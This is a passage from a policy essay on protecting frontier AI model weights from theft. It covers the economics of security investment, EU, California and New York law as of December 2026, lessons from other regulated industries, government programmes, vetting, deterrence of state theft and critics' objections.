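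Strict security can also exclude outsiders who might find problems. Independent researchers already depend on the developers for access to the best models, and a company under pressure to limit the number of people near its weights may cut outsiders first. METR's tester could find flaws in Anthropic's monitoring only because the company granted access. Giving outsiders a hardened interface can reduce the conflict between security and outside scrutiny but not remove it.

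Secrecy makes it easier for a developer to keep a powerful model for itself. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. If a developer guards a model well and never sells access, a few executives decide who benefits, and outsiders may not know the model exists. Theft would be a poor remedy, because the copy would probably go to an intelligence agency or a gang rather than to the public.

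Some critics also suspect that the leading companies use safety arguments to protect their market. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter against American limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That dispute is about restricting what other developers may publish, and a company can protect its own weights without asking for such restrictions.

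Security rules can also limit the power of a developer's leaders, if the rules apply to them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive. Under such a rule, a chief executive who wanted a private copy of a model, or a version with hidden loyalties, would need a second person's approval and leave a record. A developer already setting up two-party authorisation can include its leaders with almost no extra work, but the second person must be someone they can't easily dismiss.

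## What should governments require or provide?

A developer pays the whole cost of protecting its models, but a theft can also harm people who have no connection with the company. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that counts only its own losses will buy a security measure if

cost of the measure < reduction in the chance of theft × the company's own loss

For society, the last term should be the loss to everyone, including the company. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and other people $9 billion, the measure saves the company an average of $20 million a year, so the company won't buy it, even though the average saving to everyone is $200 million a year. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a measure costs more than it saves the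 company but less than it saves everyone.

Competition adds to the problem. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that don't. Two companies might both want everyone to have strong security, yet neither would want to go first. A rule that binds both would solve this, but it would not bind competitors in other countries.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) also gives the case against intervention: developers already want to protect their property and reputation, many have the money and skill to do it, and several have published security policies. Painter, the policy director of METR, suggests in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that such policies change what companies do. Painter has seen if-then commitments lead companies to hire more security staff,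 because executives realise that weak security could delay their next model.

Both arguments fit the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. A company loses a lot if a gang or a disgruntled employee sells its model, so both companies seem to have reached roughly the level meant to stop such thieves out of self-interest. Above that level, costs rise steeply and more of the benefit goes to other people, which strengthens the case for government action. But companies may fall short of higher levels partly because the work is slow, or because they know too little about how states attack. A legal duty would not fix either problem, though public help might.

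### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover the security of frontier models. None of these laws requires developers to reach a particular RAND security level.

| Law | Status | Words on security | What the developer decides | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Much of what counts as adequate | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
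| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" | Which attackers to stop, and how | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California's | Largely the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's requirement applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet the requirement, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

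A company that signs the security chapter must set a security goal covering "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The first two groups are roughly those that SL3 is meant to stop. The last phrase lets the company decide whether it expects attacks by states. The code lists controls, including a register of every place that holds weights, encryption, hardened interfaces, background checks and independent security reviews. A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same aim. It may also exempt any model less capable than one the public can download. Open-weight models have been catching up within months, so this exemption could soon cover many older models.

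The European Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The possible fines are large enough to matter, since a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than many companies would save by delaying a security project.

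California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures its model weights. The company can choose a weak standard, but it must comply with what it publishes. It must also publish and justify any material change within 30 days. No such law applied when Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders in May 2025, but a similar change today would probably need a public explanation.

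California's incident-reporting rule has a serious gap. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy agency copied a model and quietly used it, the developer would not have to report the theft. Signatories to the EU code report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not it has hurt anyone. California could adopt the same rule with almost no burden on developers, and over time the reports would supply some of the data that expert panels lack.

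New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have required protections that reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's approach. The amended law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

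No general US federal law appears to set a security standard for weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights", but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A January 2025 export rule on unpublished weights lasted only until May. Gekker and colleagues cite a proposal in the 2026 defence bill to set security requirements for companies selling AI to the military. The version in the final Act, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI it buys, which won't bind companies that don't want military contracts.

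A presidential order that month directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The legal future of California's and New York's rules is therefore less certain than that of the EU's.

### What other industries' rules have achieved

Mandatory security is new for AI developers, but American regulators and industry bodies have decades of experience with it in other industries. Mitch and colleagues studied the rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, classified contracts, other defence contracts and cloud services for federal agencies. (They count seven regimes, although their overview lists these eight.) They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some officials declined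 to take part because a new administration was arriving. Nevo gave the project strategic direction, so it is not fully independent of RAND's earlier work on model weights.

Companies often fail to comply with security requirements when nobody checks. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors lacked multifactor authentication and managed known vulnerabilities poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win work. Health regulators also relied on self-assessment at first and discovered widespread violations when they began auditing.

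Checks have to be good as well as independent. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Checking also takes staff, and the office that enforces health privacy rules was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. Staffing should be much easier for frontier AI, because 20 inspectors would be enough to assign two to each of ten developers.

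Voluntary standards have had mixed results in other industries. The electricity industry ran its own for decades, but some companies didn't follow them. The industry body asked for legal power to enforce them, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Payment card companies enforce their standard without a federal regulator, but their members depend on one another's networks. An AI developer can keep selling its models after a rival's weights are stolen, so the electricity case is probably the better guide.

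Government rules can also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. A ten-year-old rule would be of little use for AI agents, which hardly existed a few years ago.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes make companies hardest to attack, because little public data existed on the security of the companies covered. Their evidence mostly concerns whether companies follow rules, and it supports independent inspection more strongly than any particular list of controls.

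### Rules or results

A regulator can tell companies exactly what to do, such as giving every employee a hardware login key. It can also require a result, such as preventing a capable state from copying the weights, and let each company decide how to achieve it. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. Requiring a fence would make little sense on an open campus, where locks on the building would protect the chemicals better.

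Rules that require specific security measures are easier to understand and inspect than rules that require results. But specific measures can become outdated, and a company may follow every rule without thinking about how an attacker would get in. Rules that require results let companies improve their methods, but a regulator may find it hard to tell whether a company has achieved those results, because a careful thief may go undetected.

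Gaps in existing standards make it harder to write exact rules for AI. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five widely used sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how programs use the weights, limiting output, and keeping four independent layers of security.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators of frontier AI start mostly with broad principles, watch closely how companies apply them, and add more specific rules as knowledge improves. It places security midway between principles and rules. The right controls depend on the details of each company's systems, and nobody is sure how well AI-specific defences work. But security specialists have already written fairly detailed guidance, and regulators can draw on national security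 experts who know how states attack.

A regulator could sensibly set exact rules for established controls and judge newer ones by their results. It could require a complete register of weights, hardware keys, a second approver and a yearly test attack by an outside team, since an inspector can check each of these in days. It shouldn't set the same limit on outgoing data for every company, because the right limit depends on a company's traffic and on how far a thief could compress its model. Instead, it could ask each developer to show how long a theft would take and how likely its staff would be to notice in that time.

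Lawmakers also have to decide which companies to cover. One illustrative scheme from Mitch and colleagues sets requirements by the computing power used in training, with the strictest above 10²⁶ calculations. Computing power is easy to measure, but a distilled model can be very capable with much less of it. A rule based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely but would need reliable tests, and Painter warned in 2025 that it was becoming harder to design tasks that models fail. Regulators could use computing power to decide which developers to examine, then raise the requirements for a particular model based on its test results.

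The same scheme would create a federal regulator that could inspect developers, fine them and suspend training. Penalties for the worst failures would start at $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. Mitch and colleagues compare this scheme with certification by an industry body, voluntary cooperation, and security conditions for companies that sell models to federal agencies. The government could introduce those conditions sooner because they need no new law. But in their example, models that handle secret data would need protection equivalent to SL5. No developer is close to that, so the government would have to lower the requirement or go without the models. They recommend no single scheme, but think a regulator may be justified if frontier AI could cause catastrophes, and that lighter schemes may be enough if the risks are moderate.

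### A national programme and joint investment

Governments can also provide things that developers can't buy. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme to make SL5 possible, led by the National Security Council and the White House science office. The NSA would help companies find flaws in their software, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from and how it is shipped, to find points where someone could tamper with it.

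The most expensive part is a data centre built to SL5. The departments of defence and energy would study whether it was feasible, test small versions, and then build a full-sized one for tens of billions of dollars. The study could begin within a year. The small versions would run finished models but not train them. In an emergency, they could protect a model that turned out to be unusually important, though a spy might already have copied its weights during training. The government would own the full-sized centre, and companies would help run it in a partnership like those that run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

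Nevo also wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months in realistic exercises, using zero-days, physical break-ins and an insider's login. These exercises are probably the most useful part of the programme in the short term, because private testers can't fully imitate a state. A team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, once spent eight months attacking a federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that commercial exercises typically last two or three months.

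The first exercises could begin within a year if a company agreed. CISA and the NSA already offer such services free to some private organisations, but their teams are in demand, and CISA lost some of its testers to budget cuts in early 2025. A company might worry that officials would see its secrets or use any weakness they found to justify regulating it. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with open exercises, in which government attackers work alongside the company's defenders and show them each step.

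Companies and governments would share the cost of larger projects. Gekker and colleagues suggest direct funding, tax relief, or a promise to buy services from companies that reach a given security level. The Energy Department is a natural partner because its laboratories already guard nuclear materials and secrets. Within a year, it could offer space for a small trial and agree with a developer on who pays, who inspects and who makes decisions. A full facility would take much longer than one presidential term, so a later government could cancel it before it was finished. Public money should go to protection that a company wouldn't otherwise buy, because paying for login keys and other measures that already make commercial sense would mostly raise the company's profits.

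### Intelligence for developers

A security team that knows how a state is attacking other companies can look for signs of the same attacks on its own systems. In a hypothetical example from Mitch and colleagues, an intelligence agency discovers a campaign to trick AI researchers into revealing their passwords. It summarizes its findings without revealing how it got them, and one lead agency sends the summary to the developers. The developers search their records and report the results, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and passes the combined results back to the intelligence agencies.

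Existing channels often work less well. People interviewed for the study complained that there were too many agencies to deal with and that some of the information had no practical use. One thought the government shares too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere, and wanted more assessments that help executives decide how much to spend, such as whether a particular state is trying to steal weights.

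Within a year, the White House could name one agency as the developers' contact, and the developers could tell that agency what information they need most. They could also form a frontier AI group within the technology industry's existing centre for sharing threat information. Sharing classified information takes longer, because the recipients need security clearances and a secure room to read it in. Even then, a cleared employee may be unable to tell colleagues why they have to change something.

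Gekker and colleagues list competition law, legal liability and the fear of exposing trade secrets as obstacles to sharing security information among developers. Lawmakers could give companies legal protection when they share this information in good faith, as long as they don't use the channel to discuss prices or products. The shared database would need strong protection, because a thief could learn from it which weaknesses each developer had found.

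### Vetting with government help

Private employers can't search intelligence files, so they may hire someone the government already suspects of working for a foreign state. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for security clearances, could give full clearances to staff in the most sensitive jobs. It could instead run selected checks without granting a clearance and let the company decide what to do with the results. Or a company could submit names to an agency that compares them with its databases and answers only "pass" or "fail".

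The last method has a precedent in chemical plants, which used to check staff against a federal list of suspected terrorists. The programme identified at least ten people with possible links to terrorism who were seeking access. Such checks are quick and fairly cheap, but they would catch only people the government already knows about. A spy prepared by a capable state may not be in any database, and an honest employee who later gets into debt is not in one either.

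Companies that do classified work can already sponsor clearances, and could start with a few people who control access to weights. Given the presidential memorandum of June 2026, a small trial within a year seems possible. Running selected background checks without granting a clearance would need new legal authority and procedures. The agency that conducts the investigations also had a large backlog in 2025, so a sensible trial would cover dozens of people rather than whole companies. This limit is another reason for developers to reduce the number of staff who can access the weights.

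### Deterring theft by states

Governments could also try to make states less willing to steal. A state that weighs only costs and benefits will attempt a theft if

chance of success × value of the model > cost of the operation + chance of being blamed × penalty

Suppose a state expects a 50% chance of stealing a model it values at $10 billion, and a 40% chance that the victim's government will publicly blame it. If the operation cost nothing, the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 billion to deter the theft. If better security cut the chance of success to 10%, the penalty would only have to exceed $2.5 billion. Deterrence therefore works best alongside strong protection and is a poor substitute for it.

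Gekker and colleagues ranked a deterrence strategy first for importance. It would include a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter public warning that theft or sabotage could bring economic sanctions or diplomatic penalties. The National Security Council would have to coordinate the departments of state, defence, treasury and commerce with the intelligence agencies. Gekker and colleagues found that no office was responsible for this. Within a year, researchers outside government could work out proportionate responses to different attacks and identify which of those responses existing law allows.

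Making the threat believable is harder. The United States can often identify who carried out a major cyberattack but may be unable to prove it publicly without revealing its sources. A vague threat may not worry anyone, and a precise one could force a president to escalate a dispute or back down. A public warning might also draw attention to how valuable the weights are and how poorly companies protect them. Governments have long tolerated much spying on one another, so a state might reasonably doubt that the United States would treat the theft of weights differently.

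### What critics fear

One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules can treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing it makes them safe. A developer might assign its best engineers to writing evidence for auditors while an old copy of the weights sits forgotten on a server. The flawed payment card certificates show that this risk is real, but it depends on what inspectors ask for. Some of the evidence should come from attempted break-ins, because a well-written policy can't stop an attacker who has found the forgotten copy.

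Small developers fear that security rules will favour their largest competitors. In Painter's talk, one developer with a team of 30 said that it might have to halt its research and move everyone to security to meet the proposed requirements. A company with thousands of employees could reassign 30 of them with little disruption. Small defence contractors have made similar complaints, and some have given up military work.

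California exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its framework requirement. But a small company with an excellent model may be the easiest target for thieves. Lawmakers could instead tie the requirements to the model, regardless of the developer's revenue, and help small developers meet them, for instance with free testing or secure computing facilities that several companies share. This would cost public money, and small developers using a shared facility would depend on whoever ran it.

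Other critics worry about government leverage. An agency that can suspend a company's training, deny its staff clearances or end its access to a secure data centre could use those powers to demand something unrelated to security, such as a change in what its models will do for the military. The company would find it hard to refuse, and secrecy might prevent it from explaining the dispute in public. A law can reduce this danger by listing the grounds on which an agency may act, giving companies a quick appeal to a court, and keeping security inspectors separate from officials who buy AI. These measures don't fully protect a developer whose only suitable data centre belongs to the government, which is a strong argument against requiring developers to use a national one.

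Restrictions on foreign staff could damage the companies they are meant to protect. Only US citizens can get a full clearance, so a developer that needed clearances for everyone working on its best model would lose some of its strongest researchers, possibly to a foreign rival. Checks can also wrongly flag people because of old or incomplete records. Critics therefore prefer rules based on what each job gives access to, with individual checks that foreign citizens can pass and a way to challenge mistakes. Supporters of strict vetting reply that a state can put pressure on a researcher's relatives at home, which no interview will reveal. Two-party authorisation and hardened interfaces offer some protection against a researcher under such pressure, whatever their nationality.
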